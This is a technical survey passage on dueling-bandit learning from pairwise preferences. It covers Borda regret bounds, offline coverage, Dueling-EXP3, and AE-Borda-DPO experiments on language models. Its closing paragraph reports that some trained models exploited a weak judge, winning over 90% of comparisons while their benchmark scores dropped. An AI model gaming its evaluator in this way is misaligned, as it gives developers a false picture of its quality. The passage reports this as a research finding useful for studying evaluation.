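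UCB-Borda differs from AE-Borda only in how it picks contexts, so this comparison supports the rule for choosing contexts. The test provides no evidence for the pessimistic final choice, because all three methods used it. It also doesn't show how AE-Borda behaves when preferences are cyclic, since a reward existed in every run. The program used a Gaussian process for binary outcomes, with settings fitted to the data, so the experiment did not test the theorem's multiplier and intervals.

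Mehta and colleagues call the Borda function "a blunt tool" because the learner could choose both actions but leaves one of them to chance. This is wasteful, but it allows a guarantee that doesn't depend on a model of the opponents.

### When the data already exist

Many developers have only a record of old comparisons and cannot collect new ones, so optimism has no role. The pessimistic guarantee still holds, but the confidence interval for the best action is narrow only if the record contains enough information about that action. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* calls this requirement single-policy coverage. Guarantees for methods that choose the policy with the highest estimated value, ignoring uncertainty, generally need all-policy coverage, which means enough data on every policy they might choose.

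Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work this out for a Bradley–Terry reward that is a weighted sum of d known features. They fit the weights to n comparisons and draw a confidence region around them. They then choose the policy whose average reward is highest under the least favourable weights in the region. Its shortfall is at most of order

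(1/γ) · √(d/n) · (coverage of the best policy),

where γ is the smallest slope of the link function, so the exponential factor appears here too. The coverage term measures how poorly the recorded pairs inform the learner about the best policy's features, and a large value is bad. For a given limit on this term, no method can improve on the dependence on d and n by more than a constant factor.

Since comparisons reveal only differences in reward, the coverage term must be relative to a reference. Suppose the only two actions have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them provides information only about the second weight. The learner can find out which action is better but not the reward of either, so a measure based on absolute rewards would treat the data as useless. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract a reference feature vector, and recommend using the most common one in the data.

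In one constructed problem with four actions, the policy with the highest estimated reward has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1, however large the data set is, while the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks like 1/√n. Something like this can happen when a huge data set contains only one comparison of a bad action, and the action wins it by luck. More comparisons of other actions don't correct the mistake, but a lower bound on the bad action's reward stays low because it is based on a single result.

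The confidence region is hard to calculate for neural networks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the original model serves as an approximation, because it keeps the policy close to responses that the data cover.

### Fixed data without a reward

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, drop the reward and look for a version of the maximal lottery with a KL penalty. They first collect all the preference functions that fit the data nearly as well as the best one. They then score each policy by how it does under the worst combination of an opponent and a preference function from this collection, and pick the policy with the highest score. The shortfall is at most 4β√(C/n), where β depends on the number of candidate preference functions and C measures coverage.

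Coverage is more demanding here than when a reward exists, because the data must be informative about the lottery against every possible opponent, any of which might beat it. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) explains that in such games, data on the equilibrium policy alone give no guarantee, and that it is necessary and sufficient to have data on the equilibrium against every one-sided change of strategy.

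The Borda objective requires only comparisons that involve the best action, while the lottery in the running example depends on all three pairs. Suppose a record contains unlimited comparisons of a with b and of a with c, but none of b with c. Leaving out self-comparisons, a's Borda score is exactly 0.65, c's could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.80, and b's anywhere from 0.05 to 0.55. Action a has the highest lower bound and is the correct Borda winner. For the lottery, playing a half the time and c half the time gives the best guarantee, which is to win at least 45% of the time against any opponent, whatever the missing probability is. The true lottery wins at least 50% of the time, and more comparisons of the same two pairs would never close the gap.

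Ye and colleagues doubt that fixed data can meet their requirement for language models. They cite an earlier training run in which the final model's responses were, on average, more than e²⁵ times as likely under the final model as under the original. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two versions of Google's Gemma model, one of which might supply the data for training the other. Differences this large probably make the coverage term enormous. They conclude that the learner has to collect new comparisons, and design a second method in which one policy is the current best guess and the other explores where uncertainty is high.

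In the experiment, a model trained with a simplified version of this method on three rounds of new data won 78% of the time against a model trained with IPO on fixed data. The same preference model supplied the training labels and judged the results, so the win rate measures how well the method optimises for that judge and is only indirect evidence of whether people would agree.

### Are optimism and pessimism both necessary?

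Some recent methods aim for a good final policy without explicit pessimism. Verma and colleagues use the same worst-context regret as AE-Borda but estimate a Bradley–Terry reward with a neural network. Their learner chooses the context where the difference in reward between two actions is most uncertain, then compares the action with the highest estimated reward there against an opponent chosen optimistically. The final policy picks the action with the highest estimated reward. The regret shrinks like √(d̃/T), where d̃ is an effective number of features, and they calculate that this improves on AE-Borda's bound by a factor of about √(d̃ log T).

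The improvement is consistent with the argument for lower bounds. Verma and colleagues assume that the comparisons inform the learner about every direction in feature space. Their proof uses this assumption to limit the uncertainty about every pair of actions in every context, and when no action is poorly measured, choosing the one with the highest estimate is safe. AE-Borda leaves bad actions poorly measured by design, so there is more reason to choose its final policy cautiously.

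A KL penalty can replace either the optimism or the pessimism. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) proves that a method with such a penalty can learn efficiently from fixed data without explicit pessimism. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) finds that, with a KL penalty, a learner that always acts on its best estimate improves at nearly the same rate as an optimistic one, both under Bradley–Terry and with general preferences. In the experiments, its cumulative regret was only slightly higher. The likely reason is that the penalty keeps some probability on every response that the reference policy would give, so the learner continues to explore even without optimism. This helps only if the reference policy already produces good responses reasonably often.

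## What does learning cost when every comparison counts?

AE-Borda aims for low simple regret, which leaves out the cost of learning. To include that cost, Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, define a cumulative Borda regret that charges for both actions in every comparison. If i* is the Borda winner and the learner compares x_t with y_t in round t, the regret after T rounds is

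R_T = Σ [B(i*) − ½ · (B(x_t) + B(y_t))], summed over t = 1, …, T.

In the running example, the scores with self-comparisons are 0.60 for a, 0.50 for c and 0.40 for b. Comparing b with c adds 0.15 to the regret, comparing a with c adds 0.05, and comparing a with itself adds nothing. Wu and colleagues drop the factor of ½, which doubles these amounts but doesn't affect how the regret grows with T.

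### Charging for one action or both

If regret counted only the first action, the learner could draw every opponent at random, as in the Borda reduction, and choose the first action with any good method for ordinary bandits. Wu and colleagues note that regret would then grow like √T, up to logarithmic factors.

This is impossible when regret counts both actions. Borda scores average 1/2, so a uniformly random opponent adds an average of ½ · (B(i*) − ½) to each round's regret, whatever the first action is. In the running example, this is 0.05. A learner that has already identified a as the best action, but keeps comparing it with random opponents, has a regret of 50,000 after a million rounds. AE-Borda always draws its opponent at random, so its cumulative regret is proportional to T even though its simple regret shrinks. Regret stops growing only when the learner compares a with itself.

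Whether it is fair to count the second action's regret depends on the application. A search engine that merges two rankings into one list exposes the user to both. Someone who sees two chatbot answers and keeps the better one may lose little from the worse one. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) describes a more lenient measure for problems with a Condorcet winner, called weak regret, in which a round adds no regret if at least one of the two actions is the winner. Under a Borda version of this measure, once the learner had found the best action, it could compare that action with random opponents without adding regret.

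### Why the regret grows like T^(2/3)

A learner that compares only good-looking actions to limit its regret may get no information about which of them has the highest Borda score. Saha and colleagues construct an example in which half of the K actions are good and half are bad. Two actions from the same half each beat the other with probability 0.5, and a good action beats a bad one with probability 0.9. Every good action then scores 0.7 and every bad one 0.3. Suppose one good action, unknown to the learner, instead beats the bad ones with probability 0.9 + ε. Its score rises to 0.7 + ε/2, which makes it the Borda winner, but it still wins exactly half of its comparisons with other good actions.

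To find this action, the learner has to play good actions against bad ones, and each such comparison costs about 0.2. Detecting a difference of ε takes about 1/ε² comparisons per good action, so the search costs on the order of K/ε². If the learner instead settles on one of the other good actions, it loses ε/2 in every remaining round, which is of order εT in total. The worst case for the learner is the ε that makes these two costs equal. This is ε = (K/T)^(1/3), and the regret is then of order

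K^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

With ten actions and a million rounds, ε is about 0.02 and both costs are about 21,500, before constants.

Saha and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a smaller order of regret when there are at least four actions and at least as many rounds as actions. The preferences in their example never change, so the difficulty comes from the objective. In an ordinary bandit, the learner can stop playing bad actions once it has ruled them out, so later exploration adds less regret. Here, as Wu and colleagues point out, it still needs those actions as opponents, so the last exploratory comparison adds as much regret as the first. With only two actions the problem disappears, because comparing them adds regret of only half the gap between their scores.

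A simple calculation gives the same rate from the learner's side. Suppose it explores for n rounds at a constant cost per round, then commits to the apparent winner and plays it against itself. After n comparisons, the estimated scores are off by about 1/√n, so the commitment costs up to about T/√n. Ignoring constants and the number of actions, the total is

n + T/√n.

The two parts are equal when n = T^(2/3). For a million rounds, this means about 10,000 exploratory rounds.

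| Exploratory rounds | Cost of exploring | Cost of errors afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 32,600 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 3,200 | 103,200 |

The total is smallest at about 6,300 rounds, where it is still 18,900, so balancing the two parts is close to optimal. For comparison, √T is only 1,000. With K actions, the exploration is split among them, so the error grows to about √(K/n). The best n is then about K^(1/3) · T^(2/3), which matches the lower bound.

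### Exploring throughout with Dueling-EXP3

A learner that commits can't react if preferences change afterwards. Saha and colleagues therefore adapt EXP3, a standard algorithm for bandits whose rewards may change arbitrarily from round to round. Their version, Dueling-EXP3, keeps a probability q(i) for each action and repeats three steps:

1. It draws two actions, x and y, independently from q and compares them.
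2. If x wins, its score estimate for the round is 1/(K · q(x) · q(y)). If x loses, its estimate is 0, and so is the estimate of every other action.
3. It makes each action's new probability proportional to e^(η · total), where "total" is the sum of that action's estimates so far and η sets the speed of learning. It then mixes in a small share γ of the uniform distribution, so that every action keeps a probability of at least γ/K.

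The estimates in step 2 are right on average. The learner draws i first and j second with probability q(i) · q(j), and i then wins with probability p(i, j). Dividing by q(i) · q(j) cancels the chance of drawing the pair, so the expected estimate for i is (1/K) · Σ p(i, j), which is its Borda score. This is true for any q, so the learner can draw good actions more often and still estimate scores against uniform opponents.

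The price is noise. In the running example, suppose the current probabilities are 0.8 for a and 0.1 each for b and c. If a beats itself, its estimate is 0.52. If a beats b, its estimate is 4.2, and if b beats c, b's estimate is 33. Such large and rare values are the reason for the uniform share γ. Up to constants, the regret has three parts:

γT + (log K)/η + ηKT/γ.

The first term is the regret from the uniform draws, the second comes from learning slowly, and the third comes from noise. In ordinary EXP3, the third term is ηKT, and the regret can fall to order √(KT). Here the third term has an extra factor of 1/γ, because the estimate also divides by the opponent's probability, which can be as small as γ/K. With the best choice of γ and η, the total regret is at most 3 · (K log K)^(1/3) · T^(2/3). For ten actions and a million rounds, γ is about 2.8% and the bound is about 85,000.

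The guarantee holds for any sequence of preference matrices that doesn't depend on the learner's random draws. Regret is measured against the single action with the highest total Borda score over all rounds. The bound is on expected regret, but Saha and colleagues get a similar one that holds with high probability by adding a small bonus to the estimates of rarely drawn actions.

### Using features to explore less

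Wu and colleagues reduce the dependence on the number of actions by describing each pair with d features, as in the earlier estimator for linear models. Their first algorithm, BETC-GLM (Borda explore-then-commit for generalized linear models), compares some random pairs, then pairs chosen by the G-optimal design described earlier, and then plays the estimated Borda winner against itself for the rest of the run. Its regret is of order (d log K)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), ignoring the slope of the link function and some logarithmic factors. With a thousand actions and ten features, the factor in front of T^(2/3) is about 4, compared with 10 for K^(1/3). The cube root makes this reduction smaller than the reduction in the number of comparisons.

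The second algorithm, BEXP3, adds features to Dueling-EXP3. It has the same order of regret and allows the feature weights to change every round, but its guarantee holds only if win probabilities are linear in the features.

The exponent of 2/3 remains even when actions have features. Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound of order d^(2/3) · T^(2/3) using a matrix that again divides the actions into good and bad ones. There are 2^(d+1) actions, and the features affect only comparisons between a good action and a bad one. With so many actions, log K is roughly proportional to d, so the lower bound matches the guarantees of both algorithms. *GL-LowPopArt* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) studies a related model in which each action has its own features and an unknown low-rank matrix determines how two actions' features interact. It improves the dependence on the number of features, but its explore-then-commit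 method still has regret of order T^(2/3).

Wu and colleagues tested both algorithms over a million rounds, with 50 runs each. The first test used the difficult matrix with 128 actions. The best action always beats the 64 bad ones and scores 0.75, while its closest competitors score about 0.71. BETC-GLM and BEXP3 had lower regret than Dueling-EXP3 and a plain explore-then-commit method, neither of which uses features. An ordinary optimistic bandit method with random opponents had regret proportional to T, as expected. The random opponents alone added an average of 0.125 regret per round, or 125,000 over the run.

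The second test used 100 historical events that crowdworkers had compared in pairs. BETC-GLM again did better than the older methods, and BEXP3 did about equally well even though the win probabilities were logistic rather than linear. But the researchers fitted a model with features to the workers' answers and then simulated all responses from that model, so the test doesn't show what happens when the features leave out something that affects people's choices.

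### When the winner has a clear lead

The rate of T^(2/3) is for the worst case, in which the gap between the best scores is small enough to be hard to detect but large enough to matter. If the best action leads every other by at least Δ, the regret can be much smaller. Saha and colleagues give an algorithm, Borda-Confidence-Bound, that compares random pairs until one action's lower confidence bound exceeds the upper bounds of all the others. From then on, it plays that action against itself. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is at most

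64 · (K/Δ²) · log(2KT/δ).

The learner doesn't need to know Δ. Preferences can change from round to round, as long as the same action always leads by Δ in the average scores so far.

In the running example, with δ = 0.05 and T equal to a million, the algorithm would typically stop exploring after about 40,000 comparisons. Because the algorithm leaves out self-comparisons, each comparison adds an average of 0.15 to the regret, which totals about 6,000. The elimination method described earlier needed only about 4,000 comparisons, but it relies on preferences staying fixed.

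An ordinary bandit with the same gap has regret of order K/Δ, because each test of an action that falls short by Δ adds only Δ to the regret. For a Borda learner, each informative comparison adds a constant amount, and Saha and colleagues prove that regret of order K/Δ² is unavoidable, up to a logarithmic factor. The regret therefore has the same form as the number of comparisons needed to identify the winner. It is below the worst-case rate when Δ exceeds about (K/T)^(1/3), which is 0.02 for ten actions and a million rounds.

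### Preferences that change

If tastes shift during the run, comparing the learner with one fixed action may be too lenient. Dynamic regret compares the learner in each round with that round's Borda winner. *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2021) gave the first dynamic regret bounds for Borda scores, using a variant of Dueling-EXP3 that requires the number of winner changes in advance.

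Suk and Agarwal (2024), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*, found the best possible rate and an algorithm that reaches it without this knowledge. Suppose the run consists of L stretches of equal length with a different winner in each. A learner that starts afresh every time has a regret of order K^(1/3) · (T/L)^(2/3) per stretch, so the total is

L^(1/3) · K^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

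Eight stretches therefore only double the regret bound. With ten actions and a million rounds, the doubled bound is about 43,000 before constants, compared with about 126,000 for the earlier bound.

Their algorithm also ignores changes that do little harm, such as two almost equal actions swapping the lead repeatedly. A new stretch counts only after every action has done badly at some point in the current one, meaning that it fell short of the best by a total of at least K^(1/3) · n^(2/3) over some period of n rounds. With ten actions and a period of 10,000 rounds, this is an average shortfall of 0.1 per round.

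The learner mostly plays actions that still look good, with some uniform exploration that declines over time. At random moments it starts a fresh test of all actions, in case one it had ruled out has improved, and it restarts completely when no acceptable action is left. The drawback is that computing time grows with the square of the number of rounds.

Suk and Agarwal also connect Borda regret with Condorcet regret, using the weighted Borda score defined earlier for a general opponent distribution. If a Condorcet winner c exists and every opponent is c, then c scores 1/2 and any other action i scores p(i, c). The shortfall of i is 1/2 − p(i, c), which equals p(c, i) − 1/2, the usual Condorcet regret. Condorcet regret is therefore a Borda regret with all the weight on the winner.

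This helps to explain why Condorcet regret can be smaller. It measures each action only against the best one, and playing the best action adds no regret. In the matrix with good and bad actions, all the good ones have zero Condorcet regret, so the learner doesn't need to find the one that beats bad actions slightly more often.

The learner doesn't know which opponent deserves the weight, so Suk and Agarwal keep an estimate for every possible choice. Their guarantee requires that in each round some action does at least as well as every other against every opponent. The regret is then of order L^(1/3) · K^(2/3) · T^(2/3), where L counts only the stretches in which no single action stays nearly optimal. In an earlier bound, K · √(LT), L counts every change of winner. With 100 actions, a million rounds and 100 changes that hardly matter, the new bound is about 215,000, while the earlier one is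 a million, which is uninformative because it is as large as the number of rounds. If the winner never changes, the earlier bound is better, at 100,000.

A comparison can also affect what happens next. For example, the two products a shopping site shows may influence what the customer looks for afterwards. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2025) models this with T episodes of H steps, where the pair shown in one state affects the next state. With S states, the best possible regret is of order (H³SK)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) when T is large. If the pairs had no influence on later states, H² would replace H³, so with eight steps the influence doubles the regret. In the hardest case, the informative comparisons also lead to worse states for the rest of the episode. Tsuchiya and colleagues reach the optimal rate, up to a logarithmic factor, by making a uniformly random comparison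 with a small fixed probability in every state.

### Showing more than two actions

Many systems show several options and record only which one the user picks. Whether showing more options speeds up learning depends on how people choose. In *Adversarial Multi-dueling Bandits*, Gajane (2024) assumes that the choice among m options has the same probabilities as drawing two of them at random and reporting the winner of their duel, so each round still produces the result of only one duel. Gajane proves that the lower bound on regret is still of order K^(1/3) · T^(2/3), and that MiDEX, a version of Dueling-EXP3, comes within a logarithmic factor of it.

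MiDEX fills all m places with copies of just two actions. With four places and two copies of each action, the hidden duel is between different actions two thirds of the time and between two copies of the same action the rest of the time. An action that would win 90% of direct comparisons with the other therefore wins 77% of the rounds. To bring the average back to 0.9, the learner records 1.25 for a win and −0.25 for a loss.

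MiDEX is designed to handle arbitrary changes in preferences, so when preferences are fixed, it doesn't achieve the smaller regret that is possible when one action has a clear lead. Akash and colleagues designed SA-MiDEX for use when it isn't known in advance whether preferences are fixed. It starts by assuming they are, compares every pair many times, and then eliminates actions whose Borda scores are clearly too low. Throughout, it checks whether the results for each pair still agree with the initial estimates. If they differ by more than chance can explain, it switches permanently to an EXP3 method.

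If the preferences do change arbitrarily, the regret is of order K · √T + K^(1/3) · T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. If they are fixed, it is of order

K² · log(KT) + K · log²T + K · Σ log(KT)/Δ_i²,

where Δ_i is the gap between the best Borda score and that of action i. The lower bound is Σ log T/Δ_i², so a factor of K remains between them. It comes from confidence intervals that are √K times wider than those for a simple win rate. It may not be necessary, since Borda-Confidence-Bound avoids it when all the gaps are equal.

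The initial phase is a more practical limitation. In a run of a million rounds with ten actions, the stated settings require an initial phase of about 22,000 rounds. With a hundred actions, they require 2.6 million, which is longer than the whole run.

Akash and colleagues give one algorithm that achieves the best possible order of Condorcet regret in both cases. It uses the same trick of showing copies of two actions, which lets them apply an existing method for pairs.

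### What a reward would save

The T^(2/3) lower bound depends on good actions that tie with each other but win at different rates against bad ones. This can't happen when comparisons follow a reward with a strictly increasing link function, because two actions that tie have equal rewards and so win at the same rate against every other action. The learner can then find the better of two good actions by comparing them with each other, without using bad ones.

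Ben Yahmed and colleagues measure regret in this case by the reward of the best action minus the average reward of the two actions compared. For a Bradley–Terry reward that is a weighted sum of d features, their algorithm GINOP has a regret of order

d · √T + κ · d³,

up to logarithmic factors, where κ is one over the smallest slope of the link function. The first term matches the known lower bound and has the same order as the regret of a learner that observes rewards directly. In this sense, comparisons are as efficient as rewards. As the learner improves, it compares actions with nearly equal rewards, and the logistic function is steepest there. The comparisons that cost least are then also the most informative, whereas in the hard Borda problem every informative comparison is expensive.

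This equivalence applies to long runs. With ten features and rewards between −1 and 1, the first term exceeds the second after about 900,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. With rewards between −5 and 5, this takes about five trillion rounds. The second term may be too pessimistic. In simulations with 30 actions and only 2,000 rounds, GINOP did better than most competing methods and about as well as one that also limits the effect of κ.

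Comparisons can't be much more efficient than scores either. *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) shows this for a linear link function. A learner with access to scores can simulate a dueling algorithm by measuring two scores for each duel, which exactly doubles the regret. Lower bounds for learning from scores therefore also apply to comparisons, up to a constant factor.

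The saving also applies to Borda regret. Wu and colleagues note that a Borda gap is at most a quarter of the corresponding reward gap, because the slope of the logistic function is at most 1/4. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, an algorithm with reward regret of order d · √T therefore has Borda regret of the same order.

If the model doesn't hold, the same algorithm may settle on the wrong action. As explained earlier, a Bradley–Terry fit to the running example ranks c first if the learner compares a with c too often, as it easily can when concentrating on the leading actions. Playing c from then on adds 0.1 to the Borda regret each round, or 100,000 over a million rounds.

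The table below leaves out constants and most logarithmic factors. Each row measures regret against its own standard, so a slower rate doesn't make an objective worse. With the ten T-shirts from earlier, a learner with low Condorcet regret settles on c, which then adds 0.39 to its Borda regret every round.

| Regret | Assumptions | Order of regret | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | None; preferences may change every round | K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | Saha and colleagues |
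| Borda | Best action always leads by Δ on average | (K/Δ²) · log T | Saha and colleagues |
| Borda | Win probabilities depend on d known features of each pair | (d log K)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | Wu and colleagues |
| Borda, against the current winner | L significant changes, number unknown | L^(1/3) · K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | Suk and Agarwal |
| Borda, several actions shown | Preferences fixed, but the learner doesn't know this | K² + K · Σ log T/Δ_i² | Akash and colleagues |
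| Borda, several actions shown | Preferences change arbitrarily, but the learner doesn't know this | K · √T + K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | Akash and colleagues |
| Condorcet | Fixed preferences; winner beats action i by a margin of m_i | Σ log T/m_i | Akash and colleagues |
| Condorcet | Preferences change, but the same action always wins | √(KT) | Akash and colleagues |
| Condorcet, against the current winner | One action is best against every opponent; L significant changes | L^(1/3) · K^(2/3) · T^(2/3) | Suk and Agarwal |
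| Reward | Bradley–Terry reward, linear in d features | d · √T + κ · d³ | Ben Yahmed and colleagues |

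## Does the method work for language models?

AE-Borda compares each chosen action with a uniformly random opponent, which makes the Borda score nearly useless for text. Suppose one in a million random token strings is readable, though the real fraction is far smaller. If an excellent answer wins 90% of its comparisons with readable opponents, a mediocre one wins 50%, and both always beat gibberish, their Borda scores differ by only 0.0000004. The excellent answer loses about once in ten million comparisons and the mediocre one about once in two million, so telling them apart takes tens of millions of comparisons.

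Mehta and colleagues therefore designed a second algorithm for language models, AE-Borda-DPO. It still selects prompts where the best achievable score is uncertain, but it changes the opponents, the estimates and the final policy. It did better than random selection in their experiments, though the results were noisy. Later studies found that active selection helps in some settings but makes no difference or does harm in others.

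### Opponents from the starting model

Before a language model learns from preferences, developers usually train it to imitate example answers. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The resulting model is a natural source of opponents because it writes sensible text. The new score is

B_SFT(x, a) = the average of f(x, a, a') over answers a' that the SFT model writes for prompt x.

An answer with a score of 0.7 has a 70% chance of beating an answer from the SFT model, which is the model before preference training. The SFT model averages exactly 1/2 on every prompt, so a higher average means an improvement on that model. Each opposing answer counts in proportion to how likely the SFT model is to write it, so the score depends on what that model tends to write.

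The spread of these scores limits how much a model can learn from its own answers. Zhang and Ranganath consider a model that writes two answers to each prompt and then learns to imitate the winners. If the imitation is perfect, they prove, its win rate against its old self is

1/2 + 2 · (variance of the Borda scores among its original answers),

averaged over prompts. If half the answers score 0.7 and half score 0.3, the variance is 0.04 and the win rate rises to 58%. If all the answers to a prompt are equally good, comparing them teaches the model nothing.

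As explained earlier, weak opponents barely distinguish between strong answers, so these fixed opponents become less useful as the model improves.

### How AE-Borda-DPO works

The algorithm trains the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let g(x, a) be the increase in the log-probability of answer a since supervised fine-tuning. DPO treats γ · g(x, a) as the answer's reward, where γ sets the strength of the pull towards the SFT model, and predicts that a beats a' with probability

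σ(γ · [g(x, a) − g(x, a')]).

Training adjusts the model to make the observed results more probable under this formula. Mehta and colleagues used γ = 0.1, so if one answer's log-probability has risen by 10 and its opponent's hasn't changed, its predicted win probability is σ(1), or 73%.

The program estimates uncertainty using dropout, which switches off a random fraction of a network's internal units. It calculates the log-probability of each token several times, with different units switched off, and measures how much the results vary. The upper and lower bounds are the average plus and minus β standard deviations, with β = 4. If the log-probabilities of both answers in the example are uncertain by ±4, the win probability lies between σ(0.2) and σ(1.8), or 55% and 86%.

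Each round of training then works as follows:

1. Draw 96 prompts at random.
2. For each prompt, sample several candidate answers from the current model and several opponents from the SFT model.
3. Calculate upper and lower bounds on each candidate's win probability, averaged over the opponents.
4. For each prompt, subtract the highest lower bound from the highest upper bound, and keep the 32 prompts with the largest gaps.
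5. For each of these prompts, pair the candidate that has the highest upper bound with a random opponent, and ask the labeller which is better.
6. Update the model with one DPO step on the 32 results.

The unused prompts use computing time but no labels. Working in batches suits neural networks, which train inefficiently on one example at a time. However, the algorithm ranks the prompts separately, so it may use up several labels on prompts that are nearly the same.

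### What is left of the theory

The regret guarantee for AE-Borda doesn't cover this version, because nothing ensures that the dropout intervals contain the true win probabilities or shrink at a known rate. Adding up the bounds token by token also makes long answers look especially uncertain, so the rule may favour prompts with long answers. With a standard deviation of 0.01 per token, the bounds for a 100-token answer are 4 above and below the average. If the errors of different tokens were independent, 0.4 would be enough.

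The estimates also now depend on a Bradley–Terry reward, which is a less obvious loss. AE-Borda works even when comparisons contradict each other, but the new algorithm uses DPO to fit rewards to the comparisons and then calculates the scores from those rewards. In the running example, suppose many comparisons of a with uniformly random opponents have shown that a beats b 90% of the time and loses to c 60% of the time. A DPO fit that can give each answer its own reward would predict that c beats b 93% of the time. It would give c a score of 0.68, above a's 0.60, but c's true score is 0.50.

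Optimism would then lead the learner to test c and find that it usually loses to b. If the learner tests a and c equally often, the fit ranks a first again. But a and c have then been compared with each other twice as often as either has been compared with b, and the order reverses if they are compared more than 2.5 times as often. The scores therefore depend on which answers the learner explored.

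The final policy is also different. AE-Borda chooses the action with the highest lower bound, while AE-Borda-DPO returns the trained model. Without the lower bound, the only source of caution in AE-Borda-DPO's final policy is DPO's regularization towards the SFT model. Computing the lower bound for every possible answer isn't feasible, but the model could generate several answers and return the one with the highest lower bound. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, mentions earlier work that does this.

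### The original experiments

Mehta and colleagues tested the algorithm on eight combinations of model and data set, using GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B. All three models are far weaker than today's leading models.

| Data set | Content | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful-Harmless | Requests that call for help or for caution | GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit posts and comments in 18 categories | GPT-2, Llama-3-8B |
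| Haikus (new) | 28,000 instructions for writing haikus | GPT-2, Llama-3-8B |
| Jeopardy! (new) | 217,000 quiz questions, each with a right and a wrong answer | GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B |

GPT-4o-mini labelled the comparisons during training. GPT-4o then compared the trained model's answers with the SFT model's, judging each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the answer shown first. The win rate is the Borda score with the SFT model as the opponent, averaged over prompts, so the test measured the intended objective on average rather than in the worst case.

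The baseline was ordinary DPO with randomly chosen prompts and answers. AE-Borda-DPO did better, especially late in training, and Mehta and colleagues report gains of over 13%. They also say the standard errors were high, because they could run each experiment only a few times.

These results are encouraging but don't show why the method did better. It chose both prompts and answers differently from the baseline, so either change could explain the gain. The test also used no new human judgements. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o come from the same company and may share preferences that people don't have, in which case a model could improve on this measure without people liking its answers more.

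The Jeopardy! experiment tested whether a model could learn to leave a question blank when it would otherwise get it wrong. In the data, a correct answer ranks above a blank, and a blank ranks above a wrong answer. Models trained with AE-Borda-DPO left such questions blank more often than the baseline did, and almost never skipped questions they would have got right. But the rate of blanks was low for both methods. The comparisons used the models' own answers, so the researchers couldn't ensure that blanks appeared among them. Neither method improved the win rate much, as expected, since learning one trivia answer rarely helps with another.

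Mehta and colleagues also developed a version for existing data sets, where the Borda score with SFT opponents isn't useful. The SFT model has learned to imitate the preferred answers in the data. If it imitated them perfectly, the opponent would always be the preferred answer, and every other answer would score zero. The offline version therefore uses bounds on the DPO reward. With a Llama-7B model and 100,000 training examples, it did better late in training than random selection, a simpler uncertainty rule and further supervised training, but these results were noisy too.

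### How good are the uncertainty estimates?

Active selection helps only if the estimated uncertainty reflects gaps in the model's knowledge. Mehta and colleagues checked this on 20,560 Jeopardy! clues. Under dropout, the log-probabilities varied most for wrong answers and less for correct answers when the model did not abstain. They conclude that the estimates are at least correlated with the model's knowledge. They also tried an epistemic neural network, which adds small extra networks to represent uncertainty. It worked about as well as dropout but needed more memory.

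*RewardUQ* compared the dropout method with three others: an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model, an ensemble of eight lightly retrained copies, and a Bayesian estimate for the last layer alone. The researchers trained each on three preference data sets and tested it on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. No method was best throughout. The choice of starting model affected the results more than the choice of method did. The methods that keep the language model frozen gained most from starting with one already trained to predict preferences. The dropout method and the retrained copies did better when they started from a general-purpose model.

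The average gap between predicted win probabilities and observed frequencies was usually within 0.10, and the average errors for the bounds were even smaller. This test is weaker than the one AE-Borda's theory requires, because the researchers checked averages over groups of similar predictions, while the theory requires every interval to contain the true value at the same time. They also didn't test whether better estimates lead to better language models.

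Learners that use a separate reward model can estimate uncertainty with less computation. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) measures uncertainty only in the last layer, which has about 512 parameters, and uses it to choose comparisons.

### Does active selection still beat random selection?

On more recent models, whether the method works depends on how the learner chooses pairs and how varied the available answers are. None of the language models trained in the experiments below has more than nine billion parameters, so the results could differ for the largest models.

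In a setting close to that of Mehta and colleagues, active selection had almost no benefit. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train four models of up to seven billion parameters, each on fresh answers it had generated itself. Their active method kept the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in DPO reward. They compared this with random selection, using the same number of labels. On Qwen3-1.7B with a strong reward model as judge, both methods won roughly 50–60% of comparisons with the SFT model, with no significant difference between them. With GPT-5-mini as judge, active selection did worse. Active selection also took about 20 times as long per round.

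Active selection did help prevent failures in one fragile model. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, random selection lowered its scores on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With active selection, the scores barely changed. The results of random selection varied widely between runs, some of which collapsed completely.

The same experiments show that a high win rate, and therefore a high Borda score, can be misleading when the judgements are poor. Some models learned to exploit a weak judge, winning over 90% of comparisons while their benchmark scores fell by more than 10%.

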